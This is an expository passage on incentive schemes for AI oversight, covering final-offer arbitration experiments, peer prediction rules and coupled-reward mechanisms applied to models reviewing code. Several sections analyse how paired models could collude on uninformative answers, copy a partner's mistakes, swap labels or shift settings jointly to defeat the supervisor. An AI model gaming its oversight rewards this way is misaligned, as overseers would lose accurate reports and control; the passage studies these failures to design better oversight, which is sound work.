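Experiments also cast doubt on the claim that final-offer arbitration encourages settlement. In *An Experimental Comparison of Dispute Rates in Alternative Arbitration Systems*, Ashenfelter, Currie and colleagues (1990) drew arbitrators' preferred awards from the same distribution under each procedure, so the underlying uncertainty about the arbitrator was the same. Disputes were at least as common under final-offer arbitration as under comparable conventional arbitration. Dorobiala and colleagues put the difference at 10 percentage points. Disputes were far less common when there was no arbitrator and subjects who failed to agree received nothing.

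Dickinson points out that the two procedures also differed in the information subjects saw. Under conventional arbitration, they saw a list of the arbitrator's preferred awards, while under final-offer arbitration they saw pairs of past offers and the arbitrator's choices. This could have affected how often they settled. Dickinson's own experiment gave subjects the same information under every procedure. Final-offer arbitration still produced more disputes than conventional arbitration, but the difference was statistically significant in only some of the analyses.

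In *Reinterpreting Arbitration's Narcotic Effect*, Bolton and Katok (1998) followed pairs of students through 12 rounds of bargaining. If they failed to agree, some pairs went to conventional arbitration and the others had no fallback. Both groups learned to settle more often, but the pairs with an arbitrator learned more slowly. Dorobiala and colleagues tested the timing of final offers with 204 students. In each pair, one player knew whether the case was strong or weak, and the other made a single settlement proposal.

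| Experiment | If the parties don't agree | Pairs that settled |
|---|---|---|
| Bolton and Katok, last six rounds | Neither gets anything | 93% |
| Bolton and Katok, last six rounds | Conventional arbitration | 78% |
| Dorobiala and colleagues | Conventional arbitration | 59% |
| Dorobiala and colleagues | Final offers, submitted after bargaining fails | 44% |
| Dorobiala and colleagues | Final offers, submitted before bargaining | 63% |

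The two experiments' results aren't directly comparable because only Dorobiala and colleagues gave one side better information. In their experiment, the difference between 59% and 63% was not statistically significant, but submitting offers after bargaining was clearly worse.

The reason is that a player with a weak case could expect to gain by refusing a proposal. The uninformed player would take the refusal as a sign of a strong case and submit a generous final offer, which the arbitrator would probably choose. A player with a weak case should therefore have held out for at least $1.80, compared with $1.00 under conventional arbitration. Many of the uninformed players proposed less than $1.80. Two AI models with unequal information could have the same difficulty, so a supervisor should probably collect their final offers before letting them negotiate.

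Some evidence favours final-offer arbitration. In an experiment by Kritikos, about 10% of negotiations ended in dispute with no arbitration, slightly more under final-offer arbitration, and a third under conventional arbitration. Under final-offer arbitration, the subjects also adjusted their bargaining to the award they expected, as the Nash formula implies. *Divergent Expectations as a Cause of Disagreement in Bargaining* (Farber and Bazerman, 1987) reports that real disputes settle much more often under final-offer than conventional arbitration. But in the 2014 review *Alternative dispute resolution*, Dickinson warns against relying on such comparisons, because harder disputes may go to one procedure and the rules can differ between procedures with the same name. In the review, the better-controlled laboratory studies consistently favour conventional arbitration.

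Overconfidence may explain many of the disputes. Dickinson's review concludes from laboratory experiments that optimism is a bigger obstacle to settlement than attitudes to risk. In other experiments, Dickinson showed both sides the same 100 past awards, drawn from a distribution with a mean of 500. The side that wanted a low award expected 466, and the side that wanted a high one expected 524. Dickinson also reports that Farmer, Pecorino and Stango found that salary offers in baseball were biased in the bidder's favour, especially among less experienced negotiators, even though player statistics and comparable contracts are public. Two copies of one language model might avoid this problem by forecasting the judge's decision in the same way, unless training them for opposite sides made each optimistic.

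### What a test on language models would measure

A test of final-offer arbitration for AI oversight would need questions with known numerical answers, a judge weaker than the two models, and rewards that pull the models in opposite directions. Researchers could have a judge model decide the same question afresh a hundred times, which they can't do with a human arbitrator. They would then know the distribution of the judge's preferred answers on each question and could calculate the equilibrium offers in advance.

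The most useful questions would be ones the judge predictably gets wrong. If the true answer is 30 and the judge's median is 60, settlements near 60 would show that the models had learned to forecast the judge, while settlements near 30 would show that something in the rewards favored the truth. The researchers could then vary the fee, the order of offers and bargaining, and whether the judge runs tests at a hearing. The settlement rate would show how much of the judge's time the procedure saved. The researchers would also compare the errors in settled answers with the judge's own errors on the same questions to see whether the procedure improved the answers.

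The models would also need training under these rewards. Without this training, models told to bargain might imitate human negotiators and split the difference because people often do.

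## Peer prediction: scoring each report against the other

In peer prediction, the supervisor rewards each model according to how well its report predicts the other's, without using an arbitrator. If two models read the same program carefully, what one finds is evidence of what the other will find. An honest report therefore helps to predict another honest report, even if nobody learns whether the program has a flaw.

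Peer prediction works only if the reports being compared are related. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), a paper on using language models for research in economic theory, describes a scheme for honest grading that failed for this reason. It scored each grader's report against a statistic independent of anything the grader had seen, so giving the same grade every time scored at least as well as grading honestly. The project's internal reviewer rejected the scheme.

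### Paying for a match

The simplest version is the matching rule, also known as output agreement. Its best-known use is the ESP Game, in which two online players see the same picture and score points when both type the same word. The game's designers didn't need to know anything about what the players knew. Waggoner and Chen report that the game has produced labels for more than 100 million images.

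When half of all programs are flawed, honesty is an equilibrium under this rule, although both models score higher if they give the same answer for every program. When flaws are rare, honesty is no longer an equilibrium. Suppose only 10% of programs are flawed, and each model still reads a program correctly 80% of the time. Each model then sees a flaw in 26% of programs (8% that are flawed and 18% that aren't), and both see a flaw in 10%. If A sees a flaw, the chance that B sees one too is 0.10 / 0.26, or 38.5%. A does better to report "no flaw", which matches an honest B 61.5% of the time. At this level of accuracy, honesty is an equilibrium only if between 20% and 80% of programs are flawed.

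Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, describe the same problem on eBay. A buyer who has a bad experience with a highly rated seller will still expect the next buyer to have a good one. If the site pays for agreement, the buyer can expect to earn more by hiding the bad experience. Serious flaws in well-tested software are also rare, so paying models for agreement alone would discourage the reports a supervisor most needs.

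### Paying for a prediction

Miller and colleagues' solution, which gave peer prediction its name, rewards A for the forecast that its report implies:

1. A reports what it saw.
2. The supervisor calculates how likely B is to make each possible report, given A's.
3. B reports, and A's reward depends on the probability that the supervisor's calculation gave to B's actual report.

The reward follows a proper scoring rule, a formula under which forecasters get the highest average score by stating the probabilities they actually believe. Under the logarithmic rule, for example, the score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. The score is zero if that probability was 1, and it becomes more negative as the probability gets smaller.

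When 10% of programs are flawed, a report of "flaw" from A implies a 38.5% chance that B will report one too. A report of "no flaw" implies a 21.6% chance. The scores are:

| A's report | A's score if B reports "flaw" | A's score if B reports "no flaw" |
|---|---|---|
| "Flaw" | −0.96 | −0.49 |
| "No flaw" | −1.53 | −0.24 |

If A sees a flaw and B is honest, A scores −0.67 on average by reporting it and −0.74 by hiding it. A no longer gains by favouring the common answer, because the supervisor's calculation already accounts for "no flaw" being common.

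The supervisor can add a constant to every score, or multiply them all by the same positive number, without changing which report is best. Miller and colleagues use this to make careful work worth the effort and to outweigh a rater's outside interests. For example, if the scores are multiplied by 100, hiding the flaw lowers A's score by about 7 points, so A still does better by reporting it if its other reasons for hiding it are worth less than 7 points.

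For this method to work, the supervisor must know how common flaws are and how reliable each model is, and the models must hold the same beliefs. Suppose the supervisor wrongly thinks that half of all programs are flawed. The scores would then be −0.39 for any match and −1.14 for any mismatch, which is output agreement on a different scale. A model that saw a flaw would again score higher on average by hiding it. Miller and colleagues suggest estimating the probabilities from past ratings. *Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models* (2024) uses language models to extend the method to written reviews.

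Both models do well under this scheme when their reports are easy to predict, so they are not opponents. Miller and colleagues show how to make the scores add up to zero with three or more raters, by subtracting from each rater's score the score of another rater whose score they can't affect. This doesn't work with two, because B's score would have to be subtracted from A's, and A could then gain by making a report that B's had failed to predict.

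Uninformative equilibria also remain. If both models always say "no flaw", each scores −0.24 every time, while honest models average −0.56. According to *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016), Jurca and Faltings proved that some uninformative equilibrium always gives higher scores than honesty when there is one task, two parties and two possible signals, and the parties report only their signals.

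When the signals are positively correlated, honesty is A's best policy only if the rule rewards A more for matching B than for contradicting B, whichever report B makes. Honest models sometimes contradict each other, so they receive less reward on average than they would if A always matched B. This higher average combines the rewards for agreeing on "flaw" and agreeing on "no flaw", so the larger of those two rewards must be at least as high.

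*Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (2016) proposes punishing everyone if all the reports are the same. That makes sense in a large group, where honest reports will rarely be unanimous. But two honest models agree on 68% of programs, so they would usually be punished for agreeing honestly.

### Asking what the others will say

Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum (2004) gets the probabilities from the parties, so the supervisor doesn't need to know them. Each party gives an answer and predicts how everyone's answers will be distributed. It earns one score for the accuracy of its prediction and another for how "surprisingly common" its answer is, meaning how much more common it is than the group predicted. The second score is the logarithm of the ratio between the share of parties who gave that answer and the geometric average of the shares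 they predicted for it.

Suppose a thousand models examine one program, and everyone knows that 10% of programs are flawed. Models that see a flaw predict that 38.5% of the others will report one, while models that don't see one predict 21.6%. If the program is flawed, about 800 models report a flaw, but the average prediction was only 34.3%, so "flaw" scores ln(0.80 / 0.343) = 0.85. If the program is sound, 20% of models report a flaw and the average prediction was 24.3%, so "flaw" scores −0.19.

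A model that has seen a flaw thinks there is a 31% chance that the program really has one. It therefore expects an average score of 0.13 for saying "flaw" and −0.31 for saying "no flaw", so it expects to score higher by reporting honestly, even though "flaw" will probably be the minority answer. People who hold a view tend to think it more common than others do, so they should expect the group to underestimate how common it is.

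The parties must share a prior, and there must be very many of them. Witkowski and Parkes devised a version for two possible signals and as few as three parties. But Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, point out that the parties can earn the maximum reward in that version by all giving the same answer every time.

Another of Witkowski and Parkes's schemes needs only two parties and lets them start with different beliefs. A states the chance that B will see a flaw, then reads the program and gives a new estimate. In the example, A's figure would rise from 26% to 38.5% if A saw a flaw and fall to 21.6% if not, so the supervisor can infer what A saw from the direction of the change. Waggoner and Chen note that asking before and after limits where people can use the scheme. Asking twice should be easier with AI models, because the supervisor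 decides when a model sees the program.

### Comparing matches across many programs

Two models that always say "flaw" will agree even when they are looking at different programs. Dasgupta and Ghosh use this to separate informed agreement from blind agreement. In its simplest form, their rule works as follows:

1. The supervisor picks a program that both models examined. Each model earns 1 if their reports on it match.
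2. The supervisor picks two other programs, and takes A's report on one and B's report on the other. Each model loses 1 if those reports match.

The models must not know in advance which programs the supervisor will use for which step. If half of all programs are flawed, the results are:

| What the models do | Matches on the same program | Matches on different programs | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
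| Both are honest | 68% | 50% | 0.18 |
| Both always say "flaw" | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Both answer at random | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Both swap "flaw" and "no flaw" | 68% | 50% | 0.18 |
| A swaps them and B is honest | 32% | 50% | −0.18 |

Dasgupta and Ghosh proved that no equilibrium gives the parties a higher score than honest reporting with full effort, as long as they cannot treat some tasks differently from others before examining them. More accurate models also score higher, which gives each model a reason to examine the program carefully.

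The rule also works when flaws are rare, and the supervisor doesn't need to know how rare. If 10% of programs are flawed, honest models' reports match 68% of the time on the same program and 61.5% of the time on different programs, so their average reward is 0.065. If one model always reports "no flaw" and its partner is honest, their reports match 74% of the time in both cases, so the average reward is zero.

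But the reward for honesty shrinks as flaws become rarer. If each model is right with probability p and a share r of programs are flawed, the average reward is 2 × (2p − 1)² × r × (1 − r). With 1% of programs flawed and p at 0.8, that is about 0.007. Dasgupta and Ghosh point out that the designer can scale up the rewards, but this also magnifies the noise. At the same p, the average reward would be one standard error above zero after about 14 comparisons if half of programs are flawed, and after about 8,600 if 1% are. An incentive that weak might be hard to detect in training.

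Constant answers are still an equilibrium, although they now earn nothing. Experiments have given mixed results on whether people settle on such equilibria, as Shnayder and colleagues note. Dasgupta and Ghosh also show that a few trusted examiners can remove these equilibria. Suppose B always says "flaw", but there is a 1% chance that the supervisor will compare A's report with that of an honest examiner who is right 80% of the time. A still earns nothing by always saying "flaw" but now averages 0.0018 by being honest. The supervisor can scale up the rewards until they outweigh the effort of examining the program. The rule works without identifying the trusted examiner.

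A harder problem arises if the models can base their answers on something irrelevant that they both see. Suppose they say "flaw" whenever a program has an even number of lines. They then always match when they review the same program but only half the time when they review different ones, so each scores 0.50, compared with 0.18 for honesty. Shnayder and colleagues credit this objection to Gao and others, who recommend spot checks instead.

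Occasional comparisons with a trusted examiner are not enough here. A model would gain by returning to honesty only if at least about 74% of its comparisons were with the examiner. If only 1% were, the supervisor would have to know which ones they were and weight each about 275 times as heavily as the others.

### When the answers overlap

Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule is for yes-or-no questions. Suppose the models must instead say whether a program has no flaw, a minor flaw or a major one. Honest models answer "none" half the time, and "minor" and "major" a quarter of the time each. They give each pair of answers this often:

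| | B: none | B: minor | B: major |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: none | 40% | 5% | 5% |
| A: minor | 5% | 12% | 8% |
| A: major | 5% | 8% | 12% |

Honest models match on 64% of shared programs and 37.5% of different ones, which gives each an average reward of 0.265. If both call every flaw "major", they match on 80% of shared programs and 50% of different ones, for a reward of 0.30. They earn more when their reports don't distinguish minor flaws from major ones.

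Shnayder and colleagues proved that honesty scores best under this rule if seeing one answer always makes every different answer less likely to come from the other party. They tested this condition on 325,523 marks that students on online courses had given each other's work, covering 104 marking questions. It held for about a third of the questions with three possible marks, and for none with more. If one student gives an essay two out of five, for example, another is more likely to give it three, which violates the condition.

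The remedy, correlated agreement, counts two reports as matching if the underlying signals are positively correlated. In the flaw example, "minor" from A and "major" from B would count as a match, because the pair occurs on 8% of shared programs, more than the 6.25% expected by chance. Honest models then score 0.30. No strategy scores higher, and constant answers still score zero. The supervisor has to know which pairs of signals are positively correlated, but not how strongly, and can estimate this from the reports if there are enough tasks.

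But models that call every flaw "major" also score 0.30, so the scoring doesn't reward distinguishing the two kinds. Roughly half of the marking questions had this kind of overlap. Shnayder and colleagues also proved that for some patterns of signals, no scoring of this type can give honesty a strictly higher score than every alternative except relabelling the answers.

### Measuring information directly

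Yuqing Kong and Grant Schoenebeck took a more general approach, rewarding the parties for the *mutual information* between their reports, which measures how much knowing one report reduces uncertainty about the other. It is the average logarithm of the ratio between the probability of each possible pair of reports and what that probability would be if the reports were unrelated.

For two honest models and a set of programs of which half are flawed, the mutual information is about 0.096 bits. It is zero if either model always gives the same answer. By a basic result in information theory, processing a signal can't increase the information it carries about something else, so a model can't raise this score by blurring or randomising its honest report. In the three-answer example, honest reports score 0.290 bits and merging "minor" with "major" lowers the score to 0.278, so the models now have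 a reason to distinguish the two.

The difficulty is estimating how often each pair of reports occurs, which can take a great many tasks. Kong's determinant-based score (2020) needs only twice as many tasks as there are possible answers. For "flaw" and "no flaw", that means four programs in two batches of two:

1. In each batch, the supervisor counts how often each pair of reports occurs and puts the counts in a two-by-two table, with A's answers as rows and B's as columns.
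2. The supervisor calculates the table's determinant, which is the number of times both said "flaw" multiplied by the number of times both said "no flaw", minus the product of the two kinds of disagreement.
3. Each model's reward is the product of the two batches' determinants.

With two programs in a batch, the determinant is 1 if the models agree that one program is flawed and the other sound. It is −1 if they disagree on both, in opposite directions, and 0 otherwise. For honest models, the determinant averages 2 × 0.34² − 2 × 0.16² = 0.18 per batch, so the average reward is 0.18², or about 0.032.

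If A randomly reverses some of its reports, it multiplies each batch's average determinant by a number between −1 and 1, whatever B does, so the reward can only shrink or stay the same. Honesty is therefore a best policy for A even if B is dishonest, and it is strictly better than random reversals as long as B's reports carry some information. The supervisor needs no probabilities, but the programs must be alike and each model must follow one policy for all of them.

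### Why swapped answers pay as much as honest ones

If both models swap "flaw" and "no flaw", their reports contain as much information as before, since anyone who knew about the swap could reverse it. Any score that measures only how closely the reports are related therefore stays the same. This also applies to any one-to-one relabelling of a longer list of answers.

Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule penalizes a model that makes the swap alone, but the determinant score does not, because the swap changes the sign of both batches' determinants and leaves their product the same. Under the determinant score, each model's labels could therefore drift independently from their ordinary meaning.

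If flawed and sound programs are equally common and the models recognise both equally well, swapped reports have exactly the same statistical pattern as honest ones, so no scoring rule can tell them apart from the reports alone. If the supervisor knows that only 10% of programs are flawed, the swap is easier to spot, because it would raise the share of "flaw" reports from 26% to 74%.

A few spot checks can also show whether a model is honest or has swapped its answers. Out of ten programs with known answers, an honest model should get about eight right and a swapped one about two. Dasgupta and Ghosh consider the swap too unnatural and risky for people to adopt. Language models also start out using the ordinary meanings of the words, although the reward gives them no reason to keep those meanings.

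The schemes differ mainly in what they require in place of a judge:

| Scheme | What the supervisor must know | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Output agreement | Nothing about the parties' information | Questions whose answers are common knowledge |
| Original peer prediction | How common each answer is and how reliable the signals are | Parties who share those beliefs |
| Bayesian truth serum | Nothing about the probabilities | A very large group with a shared prior |
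| Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule | That the parties are right more often than not | Several similar yes-or-no tasks |
| Correlated agreement | Which signals tend to go together | Several similar tasks |
| Determinant score | Only the list of possible answers | Twice as many similar tasks as answers |

### What a better-informed model will report

Output agreement needs so little because it elicits less information. Waggoner and Chen proved that it has a strict equilibrium in which the parties give the best answer according to their *common knowledge*, leaving out what only one of them knows. Something is common knowledge if both parties know it, both know that the other knows it, and so on without end.

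Rewarding two models for agreeing works well enough for labelling a picture of a dog, but it can lead a model to misreport a security score. Suppose model A has information showing that a program would withstand 30% of attacks, while model B has only the average for all programs, which is 60%. If the models get a higher reward the closer their scores are, B reports 60, and A does best by also reporting 60 instead of 30.

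The parties can end up hiding things that both of them know. Waggoner and Chen give an example that can be adapted to programs. Suppose 40% of programs are sound, 35% have a subtle flaw and 25% have an obvious one. A can tell that a program is flawed but not which kind of flaw, and B notices only obvious flaws.

Suppose B starts out honest, saying "flaw" when it sees an obvious flaw and "no flaw" otherwise. When A finds a flaw, there is a 58% chance (35 out of 60) that the flaw is subtle and B will say "no flaw", so A says "no flaw" too. B can infer that A will always say "no flaw", so B always says it as well. When the flaw is obvious, both models are certain that the program is flawed, but both report that it is sound. Common knowledge alone would have supported answering "flaw", since 60% of programs are flawed.

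The newer scores don't remove this problem, but they show more precisely when extra knowledge causes it. Suppose half of programs are flawed, B is honest and right 80% of the time, and A is always right. If A can't predict B's mistakes, the truth is still A's best guess at B's report. A's better knowledge of the program then raises its average score under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule to 0.30, from 0.18 when A was also right only 80% of the time.

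Now suppose A also knows exactly which programs B will misread. By copying B's mistakes, A matches B on every shared program and scores 0.50. The supervisor then gets answers from A that are only 80% accurate, even though A knows every correct answer. Copying also raises the determinant reward from 0.09 to 0.25 and the mutual information from 0.28 bits to 1 bit. A model can therefore score higher by using what it knows about the other model than by using what it knows about the program, and a stronger model may well know more about both.

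*Surrogate Scoring Rules* (2018) explains that a peer prediction score measures how a report correlates with other people's reports, not how accurate it is. It proposes treating the other party's report as a noisy version of the correct answer and correcting for the noise. If B is wrong 20% of the time, the supervisor could give A 1.33 points for matching B and −0.33 for not matching. A would then average 1 point for a true report and 0 for a false one, as if the supervisor had an answer key. This works only if A can't tell when B will be wrong, because otherwise A can score 1.33 every time by copying B.

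Miller and colleagues discuss a human version of this, the "yes man" who tells the boss what the boss already thinks. They conclude that no scoring rule can extract such an employee's own view if the employee also has separate evidence of the boss's view. The best remedy they offer is to ask more questions. On a grant panel of economists and computer scientists, for example, each reviewer could rate a proposal from both points of view, so that an economist who guesses what the computer scientists will think can report that guess separately.

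That works because the other reviewers can judge both aspects too, but it doesn't help with a type of flaw that B can't recognise at all. The supervisor could instead pair A with an equally capable model. Waggoner and Chen make a similar suggestion for people, pointing out that a group of experts has more common knowledge to report. But two equally capable models may also miss the same flaws, and peer prediction rewards them for agreeing even when they are both wrong.

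## Rewards that depend on what both agents do

A peer prediction score may not outweigh a model's other preferences, such as a preference for seeing code released. The supervisor can increase the reward tied to the score until it does, or can pair agents biased in different directions and design their rewards so that the two biases cancel. Economists first studied the second approach in human experts.

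### Two biased experts

Suppose a decision-maker has to choose a number, such as a tax rate, and the only expert who knows the best rate would like a higher one. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel proved in 1982 that the expert won't reveal everything in any equilibrium if talk is free and the decision-maker can't commit in advance to how to use the advice. *A model of expertise* (Krishna and Morgan, 2001) adds a second expert, whom the decision-maker consults after hearing the first. Consulting both is always worthwhile if their biases are opposed, and never if they are biased in the same direction. Even with opposed biases, one statement from each expert doesn't reveal everything, but full revelation becomes possible if they can also rebut each other.

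Battaglini (2002), in *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, proved that when a decision has two dimensions, two experts can reveal everything in equilibrium, however large their biases. The decision-maker believes each expert only on the matter where that expert and the decision-maker want the same thing.

For example, suppose two numbers describe the outcome and the decision-maker wants both to be 0. Expert 1 wants (0, 2) and expert 2 wants (2, 0), and each expert's loss is the squared distance from their ideal. The decision-maker relies on expert 1 for the first number and expert 2 for the second. If expert 2 is honest, the second number will be 0 whatever expert 1 says. Expert 1 can change only the first number and also wants it to be 0, so expert 1 has no reason to lie. For other pairs of ideals, the decision-maker has to choose different axes, which works unless both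 experts' ideals lie on a single line through the decision-maker's ideal.

When there is only one number to report, two experts can contradict each other, so the decision-maker needs a rule for whom to believe. Battaglini's 1999 working version shows that truthful equilibria relying on such a rule break down if there is even a tiny chance that an expert is mistaken. The experts' reports can't conflict when there are two numbers, because each expert answers a different question.

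Battaglini calls the two-number equilibrium "collusion proof", meaning that the experts have no other equilibrium that suits them better. Both could still gain by agreeing to each move their own number to 1, which would make the outcome (1, 1) and cut each expert's loss from 4 to 2. But expert 1 could then cut their loss to 1 by moving the first number back to 0, and expert 2 could do the same with the second number. The equilibrium is therefore safe only if the experts can't enforce an agreement.

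Battaglini also notes that full revelation would be much easier for a decision-maker who could commit to a policy that was bad for everyone whenever the reports disagreed. A developer who sets training rewards can make such a commitment. *Full Extraction of the Surplus in Bayesian and Dominant Strategy Auctions* (Cremer and McLean, 1988) shows how much a seller can gain from commitment when bidders know something about one another that the seller doesn't. For instance, a bidder who thinks an oil field is rich will expect rivals to think so too. The seller can attach a side bet on the rivals' bids that breaks even for an honest bidder and loses money for one who pretends to think the field is poor. With large enough bets, the seller can earn as much on average as if they knew every bidder's true valuation.

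### Scoring agents that also act

Bergemann and colleagues apply this idea to AI agents. They use the word "type" for everything private about an agent, including its preferences, its abilities and its beliefs about the other agent. Each agent reports a type, receives a recommended action and then acts. With two agents, each one's reward is

Λ × [2β(s) − Σβ²] − u.

β stands for the beliefs an agent of the reported type would hold about the other agent. β(s) is the probability those beliefs assign to the other agent's actual report, and Σβ² is the sum of the squares of all the probabilities. The expression in square brackets is a proper scoring rule, weighted by the positive number Λ. The last term, u, is the benefit an agent of the reported type would get from the actions taken, and subtracting it removes the agent's own stake in those actions. If the agents' actions aren't among those the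 supervisor wants, the reward is minus infinity.

The scheme requires that no two possible types of an agent hold the same beliefs about the other agent. An agent that pretends to be another type then loses, on average, a reward of Λ times the squared distance between the two types' beliefs. The supervisor can make Λ large enough to outweigh any benefit from lying, because larger training rewards require no extra resources. Bergemann and colleagues prove that the supervisor can then induce any behaviour the agents are capable of.

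The paper's two-type example can be applied to code review. An agent is type H if it finds no flaw in a program and type L if it finds one. Half of all programs are sound, and both agents are type H on those. On a flawed program, exactly one agent finds the flaw, so one is type L and the other is type H. Each agent must then approve or block the program, and both prefer to approve. The supervisor wants both agents to approve sound programs and block flawed ones.

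An agent that finds nothing thinks there is a 2/3 chance that the other also found nothing. An agent that finds a flaw is certain that the other missed it. With Λ set to 1, these beliefs give the following scores:

| Agent's report | Score if the other reports H | Score if the other reports L |
|---|---|---|
| H | 7/9 | 1/9 |
| L | 1 | −1 |

If the other agent is honest, an agent of type H expects a reward of 5/9 from reporting H and 1/3 from reporting L. An agent of type L expects 1 from reporting L and 7/9 from reporting H. Honest reporting raises the expected reward by 2/9 in both cases. The supervisor tells both agents to approve only if both report H, which gives the right decision on every program. Neither agent could always decide correctly alone, because an agent that finds nothing doesn't know whether the program is sound.

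The supervisor must know in advance what every possible type of agent believes. In return, it can learn what agents want and are able to do as well as what they know, and the agents needn't share a prior.

The requirement that beliefs differ can fail even when two versions of a model have different preferences. Suppose both versions find flaws equally well and hold the same beliefs about their partner, but only one wants flawed programs released. Any given report earns both versions the same expected score, so the score gives neither a reason to reveal which version it is. A supervisor would most want to detect this kind of hidden preference. Heifetz and Neeman (2006), in *On the Generic (Im)Possibility of Full Surplus Extraction in Mechanism Design*, raise the same difficulty for auctions. They argue that Cremer and McLean's result is much less general than it seemed, because people's beliefs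 about others may not determine their own preferences.

Types with nearly identical beliefs are also a problem. If two types differed by only one percentage point in the probability they assigned to the other agent reporting H, the penalty for lying would be just 0.0002 × Λ. Deterring a lie worth 1 unit would then take a Λ of at least 5,000. *Extraction of the surplus in standard auctions* (2003) cites an earlier finding that the auction result fails when bidders' losses are limited. A developer who caps rewards to keep training stable would face a similar limit.

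### What the two agents could gain together

Bergemann and colleagues prove that neither agent gains by misreporting if the other is honest. They don't calculate what the pair could gain by misreporting together, but readers can work it out from the table of scores.

When a program is sound, two honest agents both report H and score a total of 14/9. When it is flawed, the one that reports H scores 1/9 and the one that reports L scores 1, for a total of 10/9. The average of the two totals is 12/9.

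| What the agents report | Pair's average score | Could one agent gain by changing alone? |
|---|---|---|
| What they found | 12/9 | No |
| Both always H | 14/9 | Yes |
| One always L, the other always H | 10/9 | No |

If both agents always report H, each scores 7/9, compared with an average of 6/9 for honesty. The supervisor then approves every program, including the flawed half. This collusion is unstable because either agent could raise its score to 1 by switching to L, which would leave its partner with 1/9. A larger Λ doesn't make the collusion less stable, since it multiplies the gains from colluding and from switching to L by the same factor.

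If one agent always reports L and the other always reports H, neither can gain by changing its strategy. This equilibrium is uninformative, and the supervisor blocks every program. The agent that always reports L scores 1, more than it would average if both were honest, but the other agent scores only 1/9.

The supervisor could make collusion less attractive by deducting 4/9 from each agent's reward whenever the other agent reports H. An agent can't affect that deduction, so its own incentive to be honest doesn't change. The pair's average reward would then be 6/9 in all three rows of the table. No further adjustment could make honesty strictly better for the pair if their total reward depends only on their reports, because the agents can always find the combination of reports with the highest total and send it every time, which gives them at least as much as honesty.

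Economists have found a similar loss in more general models. *Mechanism Design with Collusion and Correlation* (Laffont and Martimort, 2000) shows that when the parties' private information is correlated, a designer who has to guard against collusion cannot achieve the ideal outcome. The shortfall disappears as the correlation becomes almost perfect.

### Making opposite biases cancel

Bergemann and colleagues' next scheme, which they call coupled rewards, needs agents with opposite goals, unlike the code review, where both agents had the same goal.

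Suppose two agents each set the temperature in one half of a data centre. Both know the right temperature, θ, but the supervisor does not. Agent 1 wants its half to be b₁ degrees above θ, and agent 2 wants its half to be b₂ degrees above θ, where a negative number means cooler. Each agent's loss is the squared difference between the temperature it sets and the one it wants. If the agents set temperatures a₁ and a₂, the supervisor's loss is (a₁ − θ)² + (a₂ − θ)². If the biases b₁ and b₂ are 1 and −1 and the supervisor does nothing, each agent sets the temperature it wants and the supervisor's loss is 2.

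The supervisor doesn't know the biases but does know how they are related. Agent 2's bias is b₂ = f(b₁), where f is a continuous, decreasing function and f(0) = 0. If agent 1 likes its half too warm, agent 2 must therefore like its half too cool. Let D = a₂ − a₁ be the difference between the settings, and let g be the function that recovers b₁ from the difference b₂ − b₁. The supervisor picks a small positive number η and adds these rewards:

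r₁ = 2η ∫₀^(D/η) g(s) ds + D²/2

r₂ = −2η ∫₀^(D/η) [g(s) + s] ds + D²/2

Bergemann and colleagues prove that the agents then have exactly one equilibrium, with the settings

a₁ = θ − (η/2)(b₂ − b₁) and a₂ = θ + (η/2)(b₂ − b₁).

The supervisor's loss is (η²/2)(b₂ − b₁)², which it can make arbitrarily small by reducing η. If the biases are 1 and −1 and η is 0.1, agent 1 sets its half 0.1 degrees too warm and agent 2 sets its half 0.1 degrees too cool. The loss falls from 2 to 0.02.

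The formulas are much simpler if the supervisor knows that the biases are always equal and opposite. At an η of 0.1, each agent's reward is then −4.5D², a penalty for differing from the other agent. Agent 1's preference pushes its setting up and agent 2's pushes its setting down, while the penalty brings the settings closer together. Both settings end up close to θ, the midpoint of the agents' preferred temperatures.

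Penalising disagreement would not be enough if the biases were unequal. For biases of 1 and −2, the midpoint is half a degree too cool. If the supervisor knows that agent 2's bias is always −2 times agent 1's, the formulas correct for this by penalising agent 2 more heavily, at 6.17D² against 2.83D² for agent 1. The settings are then centred on θ again. The correction works only if the supervisor has the right relationship, as these cases with an η of 0.1 show:

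| True biases | Relationship the supervisor assumes | Agents' errors (degrees) | Supervisor's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and −1 | b₂ = −b₁ | 0.10 and −0.10 | 0.02 |
| 1 and −2 | b₂ = −2b₁ | 0.15 and −0.15 | 0.045 |
| 1 and −2 | b₂ = −b₁ | −0.35 and −0.65 | 0.545 |
| 1 and 1 | b₂ = −b₁ | 1 and 1 | 2 |

In the last case, the agents agree exactly, but the scheme has achieved nothing. A supervisor who saw only the settings would think the result was perfect.

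The scheme requires each agent to see θ exactly, know its own bias and be able to work out the other's. The supervisor must know the curve that links the two biases. Bergemann and colleagues accept that real biases may not lie on a known curve, and leave open how a supervisor should couple rewards in that case.

The supervisor doesn't need to be told θ, because the agents' own preferences tie their settings to it. Each agent prefers a temperature a fixed distance from θ. If the agents cared only about their training rewards, any two equal settings would be an equilibrium, however far from θ. The scheme therefore suits agents that already care about the task but are somewhat biased, and doesn't protect against agents that are indifferent to it.

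### Moving both settings together

The coupled rewards depend only on the difference between the two agents' settings. If both agents lower their settings by the same amount, their rewards don't change, so two agents acting together can shift both settings in a direction they prefer. Bergemann and colleagues' proof covers only changes that one agent makes alone, but the effect of a joint shift is easy to calculate.

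Take biases of 1 and −2, with the supervisor using the correct curve. The agents start with errors of 0.15 and −0.15. If both settings move by c, the agents' combined loss from missing the temperatures they like is

(0.15 + c − 1)² + (−0.15 + c + 2)².

This is smallest when c is −0.5, the average of the two biases. The agents' errors become −0.35 and −0.65, and the supervisor's loss rises from 0.045 to 0.545, exactly as happened when the supervisor assumed the wrong curve.

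The agents' combined loss falls by 0.5, but agent 1 is worse off by 1.1 and agent 2 is better off by 1.6. Agent 1 would therefore agree only if agent 2 could compensate it, for example by making a concession on another task. No joint shift benefits both agents, because one does better with warmer settings and the other with cooler ones. In the code review, by contrast, always reporting H raised both agents' scores, so neither needed compensation.

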